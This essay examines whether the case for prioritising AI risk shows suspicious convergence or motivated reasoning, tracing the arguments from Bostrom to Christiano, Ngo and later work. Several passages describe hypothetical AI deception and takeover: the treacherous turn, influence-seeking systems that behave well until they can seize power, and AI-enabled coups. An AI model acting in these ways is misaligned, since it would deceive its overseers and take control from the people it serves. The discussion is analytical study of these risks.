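# Suspicious convergence and reasoning to a fixed conclusion in AI risk prioritization

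## What changed in the case for putting AI risk first, and what did not

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Since about 2016, some of its main organizations have ranked the risks of advanced artificial intelligence at or near the top of the world's problems. The arguments for that ranking changed over roughly the same period. In 2014, the best-known argument described a machine that would leap past human ability and take control of the future. By 2019, people who shared the conclusion were giving half a dozen reasons for it, most of which did not depend on such a leap.

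Two ideas suggest that we should worry when new reasons are offered for an old conclusion. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes on effective altruism, gave the name "suspicious convergence" to the unlikely and convenient finding that what someone already favored is also best by a new standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped the neighboring "rationalist" community, warned against writing the bottom line first, which means fixing the conclusion and then collecting arguments for it. Whether either warning fits the case of AI depends a good deal on which premises were abandoned, when they were abandoned, and whether the people who hold the conclusion now are the same people who held the old argument.

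### What it means to put AI first

A "cause" here is a problem that a donor or worker could choose to spend money or time on, such as malaria or nuclear war. Ranking causes means estimating where an extra dollar or year of work would do the most good. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, judges causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Holden Karnofsky applied these criteria to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), when he led the organization. He thought AI risk was important because he saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He thought it was neglected because few people were doing technical work on it. Tractability had long been his main reservation, but conversations about technical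 problems that researchers could start on immediately removed much of his doubt.

The AI-first conclusion is the claim that reducing risk from advanced AI should be the top priority for people trying to do the most good. Showing that AI is dangerous does not establish this claim, because it compares AI with other causes. Someone might think AI is very dangerous and still put malaria first because they believe nothing anyone does about AI today would help. The claim also does not require disaster to be probable. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident did not have a high overall likelihood, but he gave the cause high priority because of the stakes. For many who rank AI first, those stakes include existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

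### The argument of 2014

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine smart enough to improve itself would keep finding improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) took Good's idea as the starting point for a research program on preventing catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave the argument its fullest form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and Bostrom's classic argument is that a sudden jump in capability would give one misaligned system control of the future.

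Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three features of the version in Bostrom's book. Bostrom locates the danger in the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend. He relies on the discontinuity assumption, the premise that AI capability will leap suddenly instead of growing gradually. He concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely.

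"Discontinuity" can sound vaguer than it is. The research group AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), measures one in years: how long would progress at the old rate have taken to produce the same gain? By that measure computer chess had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.)

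Adamczewski identified three steps of the book's argument that depend on a sudden leap in AI capabilities. One is the claim that a single system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. If progress is gradual, the second-best system is only a little worse than the best, so the leader has rivals that can resist it.

Another is the claim that engineers cannot solve alignment by trial and error. If progress is gradual, weak systems with bad goals should misbehave first, on a scale that people can survive and learn from. A sudden leap would remove that chance to learn. Readers of Adamczewski's summary disagreed, though, about how much gradual progress would help. One pictured decades of worsening accidents and bitter politics in which nobody gets alignment right. Another pointed out that early misalignment might be obvious but hard to fix, and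 that people might keep running the system because it was still useful.

The last step is the "treacherous turn". In the extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines years in which machines become safer as they get smarter. Self-driving vehicles crash less and military robots hit fewer bystanders. A research team then tests a more general AI in a closed environment, and it behaves better as its intelligence grows. But it cooperates because it is weak, and once it is strong enough, it turns on its makers without warning. Although most of this story is gradual, including the growth in the tested system's intelligence, it depends on there being no middle stage in which systems are clever enough to attempt deception but not clever enough to get away with it. Without a discontinuity, we would expect to catch some systems at that stage.

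People influenced by the book did not necessarily expect a discontinuity. One commenter on Adamczewski's summary thought that many of them put its probability below 50%, perhaps well below, but still considered it worth preparing for. For such people, a fall in that probability would weaken the case without removing it.

### The other arguments, by date

A replacement argument comes to support a conclusion after an earlier argument for it has weakened or been dropped. The most important candidate is gradual loss of control, as machines do more of the work and make more of the decisions. It doesn't fit the definition neatly, because it is as old as Bostrom's book. On August 23, 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* that economic growth would become much faster, human wages would collapse and human values would no longer be the only ones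 shaping the future.

The case Karnofsky published on Open Philanthropy's behalf in 2016 also differed somewhat from Bostrom's. His "accident risks" were close to the alignment problem, but he added "misuse risks", in which authoritarians or terrorists use AI to develop enormously powerful technologies. He said rapid and unexpected improvement could amplify the risks, but did not make it a premise.

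On 23 February 2018, AI Impacts published a review that criticized the discontinuity assumption at length. Its researchers had verified only about five cases in the history of technology in which a single advance delivered more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. They then examined arguments that AI would be an exception. One was that developers can copy a finished system at almost no cost, so one AGI could quickly become a vast number. The researchers replied that this is true of all software, and that each copy normally displaces something only slightly worse. They found none of the arguments convincing but still considered the question open.

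The next day, Katja Grace (2018) discussed the question on the group's blog in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, and Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that gradual development was more likely. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform economies and armies. His "slow" takeoff is therefore slow only compared with a sudden one.

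Other writers were meanwhile considering AI risks beyond misalignment. The political scientist Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) listed labor displacement, inequality and oligopolistic markets among the sources of what he called extreme governance challenges. In an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization in the effective altruism movement, he said that even the AI techniques of the time could create extreme systemic risks, given more data, sensors and computing power. Dafoe (2022) later sorted the dangers into four clusters. Two of these were great-power war and "value erosion from competition", the worry that rivals under pressure gradually give up things they care about to keep pace.

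In January 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo came back from a conference on beneficial AGI struck by how varied the participants' reasons were. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he counted six, and called them distinct in the sense that a person could believe any one without the rest:

1. **Dangerous maximizers.** This is the classic argument. A superintelligent system pursues a goal that does not quite match human values, improves too fast for anyone to correct it, and takes control.
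2. **Target loading.** Even if people knew exactly what they wanted, nobody knows how to build an agent that actually tries to do it. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, and humans want all sorts of other things.
3. **Prosaic alignment.** AI systems that need no deep new insight become the dominant economic actors. Competition punishes anyone who slows down to align them, and people lose the ability to correct them. Ngo credits this one to Christiano.
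4. **Human safety.** No human is safe to trust with absolute power over the very long run, so an AI that faithfully carries out one person's values could still produce a bad future.
5. **Misuse and vulnerabilities.** People use obedient AI to invent weapons, entrench a totalitarian state or run enormous projects with fatal bugs in them.
6. **Large impacts.** AGI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, so work on steering it could be very valuable. The researcher Ben Garfinkel had noted that this also requires feasible ways to steer.

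Of the six arguments, only the first, as Ngo states it, depends on a sudden jump. He added that most of the others grew out of it or build on it, so the six were not discovered independently, though they are logically separable. He also thought the growing number of arguments was a weak sign of motivated cognition.

Two months later, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gave the gradual story its best-known form. In the first half, machine learning makes people far better at pursuing whatever they can measure. Police forces, for example, lower the number of reported crimes by hiding information about their failures, and similar substitutions spread through companies and legislatures until human intentions no longer steer events. In the second half, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so helps them gain it. Then a shock such as a war or a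 cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover. Christiano wrote that a fast takeoff would make all this worse, but that he was scared even if the transition took several years. He also said that none of the concerns was new. One reader complained that the post's mild wording hid the scenario's ending, in which machines command military force that humanity cannot defeat. On that reading, the scenario differs from Bostrom's much more in how it unfolds than in how it ends.

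In his account, published that May, Adamczewski noted that the arguments had weakened as well as changed in content. The newer ones were generally less detailed. Christiano and Grace seemed agnostic about whether the harms they described counted as existential risks, and misuse, war and value erosion rarely reached existential scale. So several of the newer arguments dropped both the leap and Bostrom's conclusion that existential catastrophe is likely. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes a smaller shift, in which confidence in a discontinuous takeoff fell but basic assumptions did not change completely.

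After 2020, the alignment argument returned in a more careful form. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out, one by one, premises about what will happen by 2070. The first is that it will be possible and affordable to build systems that make and carry out plans and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat power-seeking and rapid self-improvement as two separate arguments. They explain that AI systems could gain power through an intelligence explosion, but also through sheer numbers or because people hand over control to them for their usefulness.

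The way people picture advanced AI has also changed. Bostrom imagined programmers giving an AI a formal criterion of success, which it would satisfy in a ruinous way. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, a personal essay from about ten years after Bostrom's book, contrasts this with language models, which take requests in ordinary language and are good at interpreting them as the user intended. The essayist lowered their estimate of the probability of doom as a result, but kept working on AI safety.

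Speed came back into the discussion in 2025 with *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought. The paper starts from AI that can do the work of human researchers and so compress decades of development into years or months. AI Impacts had explained that such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before, though it could look much like one from outside. The paper covers not only misaligned AI but also new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, and takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence.

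Two more detailed arguments appeared the same year. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that economies and states will stop serving people once they no longer need people's labor. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a small group could seize power by using AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always required. The classic case for putting AI risk first was no longer the only one, but it still had defenders. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated it, with extinction as the expected result, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

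### What stayed fixed, and for whom

80,000 Hours has the clearest record of a constant ranking. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) states that the organization has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, though this is a recollection nine years later. The same page says that the effort behind the ranking varied over time and between programs. In 2025 the organization changed its effort but not its ranking. Niel Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced on March 20 that the group would put its proactive work into AGI and do little or no research on careers in unrelated causes. The reasons were that AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was still time to influence it before laws and norms were settled.

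80,000 Hours has since changed even that rationale, but not its strategy. After January 2026 it replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade", explaining in a footnote that it now thinks arrival between 2030 and 2035 is more likely than arrival by 2030.

Open Philanthropy's record shows that it gave AI risk high priority and kept funding it alongside other causes, but not that it held the AI-first conclusion in its strict form. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. His fuller essay called it a larger "bet" than any other focus area, but he meant senior staff time and not necessarily money, and he promised a formal review in about a year. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a news report from later in 2016,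 put AI near the top of the funder's priorities rather than first. Open Philanthropy went on to run a dedicated AI program, whose stated rationale covered misuse, accidents and harmful effects on society, and kept separate programs for other causes, including biosecurity and scientific research.

Ngo's warning was about "a field", and a field can keep its conclusion but change its reasons without any member changing theirs. Christiano wrote about gradual loss of control in both 2014 and 2019. Yudkowsky warned of an intelligence explosion in 2010 and made the classic case again in 2025. If readers simply pay more attention to Christiano than they used to, the field's main argument changes even though neither man has replaced his own. Newcomers have the same effect. One commenter on Adamczewski's summary said there were surely people in 2010 who thought the main risk was bad actors using AI,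 and that more of them now count as part of the community.

Organizations are only somewhat more like individuals, because their leaders change. Bowerman became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in January 2024, eight years after the ranking he invoked in his announcement. Adamczewski found it hard to tell which arguments actually motivated people who prioritized AI, and asked them to say which were crucial to them.

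## How the two warnings work: suspicious convergence and the bottom line

Asking people which arguments are crucial to their beliefs, as Adamczewski did, works only if they can identify them correctly. Lewis and Yudkowsky both thought people often misjudge why they believe what they do, and each described a sign to look for. Lewis starts from a statistical fact about rankings, while Yudkowsky asks whether a person's evidence came before or after their decision.

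### The opera and the scatterplot

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Lewis, 2016), Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she mainly cares about human welfare. Oliver answers that donating to the opera is also best for human welfare. He might be right, but we suspect he loves opera and went looking for reasons to support it.

Lewis explains the suspicion with a scatterplot. Each option is a dot, placed by how much it does for the arts and how much it does for welfare. If the two standards are unrelated, the dots form a shapeless cloud, which he calls no convergence. If the standards are perfectly correlated, the dots fall on a straight line, and the best option by one standard is certain to be the best by the other. He calls this strong convergence. Most real pairs of standards lie somewhere between, and their dots form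 an ellipse, which he calls weak convergence. For example, people who run fast also tend to throw far, because general fitness helps with both, but the correlation is loose. Lewis thinks weak convergence holds between the causes effective altruists care about, so that what helps reduce global poverty is generally good for the far future as well.

So Eleanor should think somewhat better of the opera once she hears that it is best for the arts. This also slightly raises the chance that it is best for welfare, but that chance stays low, partly because the two goals can trade off at the extreme. For example, an ordinary fit person runs and throws well, but an elite runner trains for running at the expense of throwing.

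The other reason is chance, which applies even where there are no trade-offs. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) had already illustrated this with a toy model. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated to each other. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, roughly 500 are three above. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread.) Ten people are too few to expect one of them to be exceptionally conscientious. Among the 500, about eleven should be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and each of them would be richer than someone four above average in intelligence but only average in conscientiousness. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group.

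How unlikely a double win is depends heavily on the number of options. With unrelated standards and 1,000 options, the chance that the same one comes top on both is exactly 1 in 1,000, since the winner on the arts has the same chance as any other option of winning on welfare. With only two options a double win is common. For scores that follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, gives the chance as

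$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the same option wins on both standards is 1/2 + 1/6, or two in three. To see why, we can draw the standards as two arrows separated by an angle whose cosine is the correlation r, which here means 60 degrees. The difference between the two options is a third arrow pointing in a random direction. Different options win on the two standards when that arrow falls in either of two 60-degree wedges, which together make up a third of the circle.

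Between those extremes, the chance drops quickly. In Gwern's simulations with ten options, a correlation of 0.25 gives a double winner about 18% of the time, compared with 10% if the standards were unrelated. Even odds require a correlation of about 0.78 with ten options and about 0.91 with a hundred. Lewis remarks that even a factor that explains half the variance in an outcome (a correlation of about 0.71) is remarkably strong by the standards of social science.

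Lewis lists three conditions that make a double win more likely. Two of them, few options and a strong correlation between the standards, are already visible in these figures. The third is a wide distribution with heavy tails, where a few options score enormously higher than the rest and the ellipse stretches out towards a point. This condition is slightly awkward for him, because effective altruists often believe that charities and causes are distributed this way. He acknowledges this but still thinks double wins are uncommon in the cases they care about.

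The argument applies to claims that something is best, not to claims that it is merely good. Lewis is suspicious if someone says that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste, but not if they say it is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, and worse on taste. One reader objected that "vegan diets" is a class, which can easily contain one diet that is best for animals and a different one that is best for the environment. Lewis agreed that his conclusion didn't follow neatly from his statistics here, though he still found it surprising that a minority of all possible diets should keep being best.

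A harsher critic, commenting under Chappell (2024), *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, thought the forum gave Lewis's essay far too much weight. The critic called the essay speculative and said that good things do cluster in practice. For example, one of the best climate charities also seems to be among the best for air pollution, and cultivated meat might help both animals and the climate. Another commenter replied that moving from coal to gas cuts air pollution about fifteenfold but emissions only about twofold, and that someone trying to spare animals would replace chicken first, while someone worried about the climate would replace beef. In each case the benefits overlap, but the best option differs. The critic accepted that the best intervention for one purpose is very unlikely to be the best for another, but argued more narrowly that where all the direct evidence is poor, a good record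 by some other standard should count for more.

Lewis had allowed for that. If all you know about the options is how well they serve the arts, the opera is your best guess for welfare. But that guess is probably wrong, and you can usually do better by looking directly for what helps welfare.

### From coincidence to bias

A claim can be unlikely without being biased. We suspect Oliver of bias because his love of opera explains his claim better than its being true would. The opera is unlikely to be best for both purposes, and it is much more likely that an opera lover would come to think so.

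Lewis suggests that Eleanor also watch for the same mistake in herself. The sign he gives is a failure of belief propagation, which means that a change in one belief doesn't carry through to the beliefs that depend on it. If Eleanor becomes convinced that the far future matters enormously, we would expect her to change where she donates and perhaps what she does for a living. She should be suspicious if she instead carries on exactly as before and keeps finding new reasons to do so.

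Lewis thought suspicious convergence was common among effective altruists. People who had picked a career before they joined the movement often kept it, then explained why it was the best one for them. Others accepted the overwhelming importance of the far future but concluded that the best way to help it was the poverty or animal charity they already supported, because its benefits were robust and work on the far future was speculative. Lewis noticed that this argument was usually left incomplete. A poverty charity's benefits to poor people now are not speculative, but its benefits to the far future are, and hardly anyone showed that these were less speculative than the alternatives or asked whether some other charity might be a better indirect way to help the far future. Almost everyone who thought poverty charities were the best way had already supported them.

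This last observation may have an innocent explanation. A reader who ran Giving What We Can, an organization that encourages donations to effective charities, said she was deeply uncertain which cause was best, but conference organizers kept asking her to make the case for fighting poverty because of her job. An onlooker could mistake that for rationalizing. She added that people who always make the best case for one view can end up believing it more than they should.

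Oliver, too, can reply that he committed himself to opera only after deciding in good faith that it was best, or that people who work in opera know things about it that outsiders don't. In his notes, Lewis proposes some ways to check such claims by looking at groups of people rather than at one man's sincerity.

One way to check for bias is to compare people who got to know opera before they thought about human welfare with people who did the reverse. If people form their views based on the arguments, the order shouldn't matter much. If those who met opera first are far more likely to agree with Oliver, one of the groups is probably biased, though we can't tell which from this comparison alone.

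Another check is which way people move between camps. If the better thinkers tend to switch from supporting the opera to supporting a malaria charity, that counts against the opera and against the idea that its supporters have special insight. Lewis shows how this check can mislead. It seemed to him that more people moved from global poverty to far-future causes than moved back, which looks like evidence for the far future. But global poverty is much better known and almost everyone encounters it first, so most people who switch would move toward the far future even if the balance of argument favored poverty.

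He suggests separating insider knowledge from insider belief by checking how well insiders do on related questions, especially whether they predict changes in the consensus. Opera insiders who are repeatedly right about other things before most people have earned some trust on the opera.

None of Lewis's examples involved people who favored far-future causes, as most supporters of the AI-first conclusion do. He admitted that he hadn't been able to think of good examples from that group, and he offered two possible explanations. He might be biased, or there might be a selection effect, because far-future causes were obscure and the few people who found them tended to be better informed. In that case, mistakes would become more common as the causes became more popular. Both explanations leave open the possibility that the problem existed and he couldn't see it.

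Lewis had also posted the essay on LessWrong, the rationalist community's forum, where the first commenter supplied the missing example. According to this commenter, Yudkowsky founded the site partly to persuade people that nothing deserved their money and effort more than work on making AI safe, and a lot of the arguments there seemed to arrive at that conclusion wherever they started. The commenter did not necessarily disagree with the conclusion, but called the convergence surprising and suspicious.

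### The conclusion in ink

Yudkowsky gave his own warning in 2007, as a parable. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one contains a diamond. There are signs of which one it is, but none is perfectly reliable. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp and may be less likely to be shiny. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the lines above with every sign that favors box B and none that favor box A.

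All of the listed signs may be real, but they had no influence on the bottom line. Suppose there are a thousand of these auctions, and an owner's bid has nothing to do with what is in the box. If the owners of box B win 500 of them, then about 250 of the 500 sheets that name box B are wrong, and they were wrong from the moment the arguer wrote the last line. Filling in the rest of the page doesn't change which box holds the diamond. If owners with better boxes tend to bid more, the sheets will be right more than half the time, but that is because of the bidding.

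The parable's second character, a curious inquirer, writes down the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. This conclusion is informative because different signs would have led the inquirer to a different number.

Yudkowsky meant the parable as a caution about one's own thinking. Suppose your brakes squeal, and you look for reasons to think the car is fine because you don't want to pay for new ones. Your decision actually came from a rule such as "never repair anything expensive", and how safe you are depends on how good that rule is. In *Rationalization* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he says that reasoning runs forward from evidence to a conclusion nobody knew in advance, while rationalization runs backward from a known conclusion to the evidence that suits it. He ties this to a rule of probability often called conservation of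 expected evidence. Under this rule, a coherent reasoner's present credence (the probability they give to a claim) equals the average of the credences they expect to hold later. If you can already tell that your inquiry will leave you more confident, either you should be more confident now or you are not really inquiring.

The obvious objection is that nobody thinks like the curious inquirer. *Against the Bottom Line*, a LessWrong post by a user called gRR, makes this objection. gRR always has a conclusion before starting to argue, because without one the argument has no direction. The conclusion comes from intuition. gRR then looks for a chain of reasoning to support it, checks the chain, and discards whatever is defective. In gRR's view, bias does harm when people stop checking too early, or keep repairing the case for the conclusion they like without doing the same for its rivals.

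The commenters mostly answered that this wasn't what Yudkowsky was warning against. A conclusion you may still reject isn't the bottom line yet. If you explore the arguments on both sides of a hunch and sometimes reject it, the exploring is part of the process that produces your conclusion, and what matters is how good the whole process is. gRR accepted this. One commenter described facing a hard decision, picking an option more or less at random, and spending hours defending it in their head to family and colleagues. Defending it was so exhausting that they tried the other option, found it easier, and switched.

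I think the reply is right, but it makes the warning much harder to apply to other people. Even when we can see that someone held a view early and still holds it, we usually can't tell whether they would have given it up.

Some cases fall in between. Another reader of Yudkowsky's parable imagined someone who pencils in an estimate of 65 when an unbiased look at the evidence would give 45. The first estimate biases how they read the evidence, but the evidence still moves them to 55. If they repeat the process, they get closer to 45. On this view, a conclusion can start out biased and improve over the years, as long as the person stays willing to revise it.

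### What a listener should do

The arguer's sheet can't improve the arguer's conclusion, but someone who hears it may still learn something. How much they learn depends on how the arguer chose what to tell them. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, which Yudkowsky (2007) wrote as a companion to the parable, is about filtered evidence, where someone had a say in which facts or arguments would be heard. For example, a coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had decided beforehand to report on those three flips, the chance that the coin favors heads is now 8 in 9. If their rule was to report every head, the same words also imply that the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 1 in 17.

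Yudkowsky also warns against taking this suspicion too far and dismissing any unwelcome argument because somebody selected it. A blue stamp on box B is still evidence, even if somebody chose to mention it. If you already know the subject well, you have probably heard your own side's best points, so the other side's choice of facts gives you no reason to assume there are more in your favor. You should be most careful when you are new to a question and have heard only one side.

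*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) argues that even a hired arguer's case is some evidence for its conclusion. Convincing arguments are usually easier to find for true claims than for false ones, so finding one counts slightly in the claim's favor, provided the listener is hard to fool. By the same reasoning, a failed search counts against the claim. As a commenter on *Against the Bottom Line* pointed out, if you know that someone has looked for a proof and failed to find one, you should become less confident that one exists.

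### The genetic fallacy

One objection to both warnings is that they attack the person and ignore the argument. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. For example, the chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but he was right about the structure.

Lewis concedes that Oliver could be biased and still be right, and that his arguments could be sound. But we rarely judge arguments purely on their merits, and Lewis thinks we would be unwise to. A friendly Christian apologist who gives reasons for believing in God has probably chosen them selectively, so we should discount the overall impression even if each reason seems persuasive. In most cases, Lewis recommends discounting what biased people say rather than dismissing it, because accusations of bias are easy to return and someone who dismisses everything partisans say will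 mostly end up entrenching their own views.

In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that whether an idea's origin matters depends on how good the other evidence is. Experiments have settled the structure of benzene so thoroughly that it no longer matters that the idea came from a dream. Without such clear evidence, an idea's origin is part of the evidence we have, and we should be especially wary if we have stopped trusting a source but all the ideas we took from it still seem right. The philosopher Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, also describes cases in which a belief's history is logically relevant. Sometimes the best explanation of why people believe something is that it is true, which supports the belief, and a better explanation of why they believe it can undercut that support.

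Forecasts about advanced AI are much less settled than the structure of benzene, so the history of the AI-first conclusion is fair evidence. It can lower our trust in a set of arguments we haven't been able to check, though it can't show that any one of them is wrong.

### One winner by two standards, or one conclusion on successive arguments

Lewis's statistics are about one option that wins by two different standards, and Oliver had to satisfy a new standard, human welfare. In the AI case, one conclusion rests on different arguments at different times. Ben Garfinkel, for example, says in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer finds the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, but that he still regards AI safety and governance as high-priority research areas. He was weighing arguments about the long-term future throughout, and changed his mind about one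 of them.

The scatterplot statistics don't apply to this case. The 1-in-1,000 figure assumes that two standards rank a thousand options independently. If we scored every cause twice, once assuming AI will leap ahead suddenly and once assuming it will develop gradually, the two rankings would be nearly the same. A malaria charity would score about the same either way, as would most other causes, and AI's score would be almost the only one to change. Whether AI stays at the top depends on how far its score drops and how big its lead was. With a large enough lead, it could lose its best argument and still come first without any coincidence.

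The warning about failed belief propagation does apply to AI prioritization. If your confidence in the AI-first conclusion rested partly on a sudden leap, then doubting the leap should lower that confidence, unless something else raised it at the same time. If your confidence stays the same and new reasons replace the old one, you are in the position Lewis told Eleanor to watch for. These replacement arguments may be there to protect the conclusion.

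The sign is harder to interpret here than in Eleanor's case, though. She had accepted something that should have upended most of her priorities. Someone who gives up the leap has lost one premise, and may not have lost much if they had other reasons all along. "High priority" also covers a wide range of credences, so Garfinkel's could have fallen a long way without his having to change the phrase. To detect a failure of propagation, we would need to know how confident people were before and after, and which reasons they were relying on at the time.

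Yudkowsky's warning needs less adjustment to fit AI risk, since his clever arguer also defends a single conclusion with a string of arguments. But the clever arguer writes all of the arguments alone, while many people contributed to the case for prioritizing AI risk. A change in the arguments therefore need not mean that any of these people reasoned backward from the conclusion.

The scatterplot does apply to one question about AI, which projects to choose, because there are many options and two different standards for judging them. Lewis noticed that when people defended animal charities for their effects on the far future, they usually recommended the same charities as before, although the ones that do most for animals now are unlikely to be the ones that do most for the far future. Similarly, research meant to stop a single misaligned system from taking over is unlikely to be the best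 protection against a small group that seizes power with obedient AI systems. "Reducing risk from advanced AI" is also a broad class, like "vegan diets", and can contain the best project by each standard. It is therefore not very surprising if the class stays on top when the argument changes, but it would be much more surprising if the best projects within it stayed the same.

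## The view that the change should lower confidence

Some people who take AI risk seriously also worry that the conclusion has stayed fixed while the reasons for it have changed. Ngo raised this worry in 2019, when he was new to AI safety research and had just counted six serious arguments for working in the field.

### Ngo's warning, before and after he softened it

Ngo first addressed the warning to individuals. He wrote that if "your conclusions remain the same" while your reasons for holding them change, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition", particularly if the people around you consider those beliefs important. Motivated cognition, or motivated reasoning, is reasoning influenced by what someone wants to conclude as well as by the evidence.

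Wei Dai, who had taken part in these debates since the early days, quoted the sentence and called it unfair to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and other pioneers. He thought they had held many of the "new" reasons all along. Ngo apologized and rewrote the sentence to describe a field whose conclusions stay the same while "the reasons given" for them change. He also now called the growing number of arguments only weak evidence against their quality.

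The revision concedes a lot, because a field's reasons can change even if none of its members rationalized. The reasons people give in print may also differ from the ones that convinced them.

Ngo offered Wei Dai three possible explanations of the shift. Newcomers might have joined because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and developed their own. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds. Or only the emphasis might have changed, because readers had misunderstood the proponents or the proponents had overemphasized some of their beliefs. Ngo thought either of the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, though he didn't think any of this reflected badly on anyone.

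None of these explanations involves a motive. On this view, confidence should fall because people who know the original arguments well now find them less convincing. Their reassessment can count directly against the conclusion, whereas a charge of motivated reasoning is only a reason to stop relying on certain people's judgment.

Ngo also gave a counterexample, which he credited to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, there were at least four different arguments for worrying about them. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have had motives as mixed as those of AI safety advocates, but its overall concern would still have been valid. This is a good answer to the complaint that there are too many arguments, but a weaker one to the complaint that the arguments changed, because the imagined campaigners hold all their reasons at once and have not had to give any up.

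### Why newcomers would drop a sound argument

In 2020, LessWrong users discussed how to interpret the fact that most people who know the arguments for AI risk well seem to accept them. One commenter was skeptical of the traditional arguments but still spent a lot of time reading and writing about the subject. The commenter asked why researchers would need different arguments if the old ones were sound, since we would expect them to refine a sound argument rather than replace it.

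Another commenter suggested that different people were now doing the writing. The skeptic agreed, but said this was still evidence against the old arguments, because the newcomers would have used them too if they had found them convincing.

This reply matters because it applies even if nobody changed their mind, but it requires telling a refinement from a replacement, and the commenters disagreed about how to do that. One case they disagreed on was "inner alignment", the problem that a trained system may end up with a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. The skeptic called this a refinement because it splits the old worry about mismatched goals into two levels, while the other commenter called it a separate problem because either level can fail on its own. The skeptic's example of a new argument was the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which people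 gradually lose control of events without any system seizing power.

The skeptic also listed two assumptions that many people on LessWrong had recently rejected or set aside. One was that we can safely picture any advanced AI as maximizing a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). The other was that such a system's first priority would be to make itself more intelligent.

The best direct reply, from a reader who had entered the field because of Bostrom's book, was that researchers may leave a problem alone for reasons unrelated to whether it is real. By 2020 the field had well-funded organizations with an incentive to show tangible progress, so people moved to problems where they could make some. Highly theoretical problems also put off many recent graduates. The skeptic had already conceded part of this by distinguishing whether a problem exists from whether anyone can usefully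 work on it now.

The argument counts against the AI-first conclusion only if some newcomers examined the old case and found it faulty, rather than just working on something else. Christiano and the researchers at AI Impacts did argue in print against a sudden leap. But the argument must also show that AI is a worse cause to work on if there is no such leap. One of the skeptic's opponents asked what the size of the leader's advantage had to do with whether people should think about AI safety at all.

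The skeptic answered that if progress is gradual, smaller accidents will come before any catastrophe and set precedents for safety. On this view, most of the productive safety work will happen when people are building the dangerous systems, and much of the earlier work will miss important details. This bears on the conclusion because it lowers the value of an extra dollar spent early. But the argument was about spending in 2020, and it gets weaker as the dangerous systems arrive.

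### Who is left to ask

The economist Philip Trammell started the 2020 discussion with an essay that offers an explanation of the agreement that could hold even if the arguments were weak. People hear a first round of arguments for a claim. Those who find it weak stop listening, and those who find it persuasive go on to a second round. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments in depth believe the claim, and this can happen whether or not it is true.

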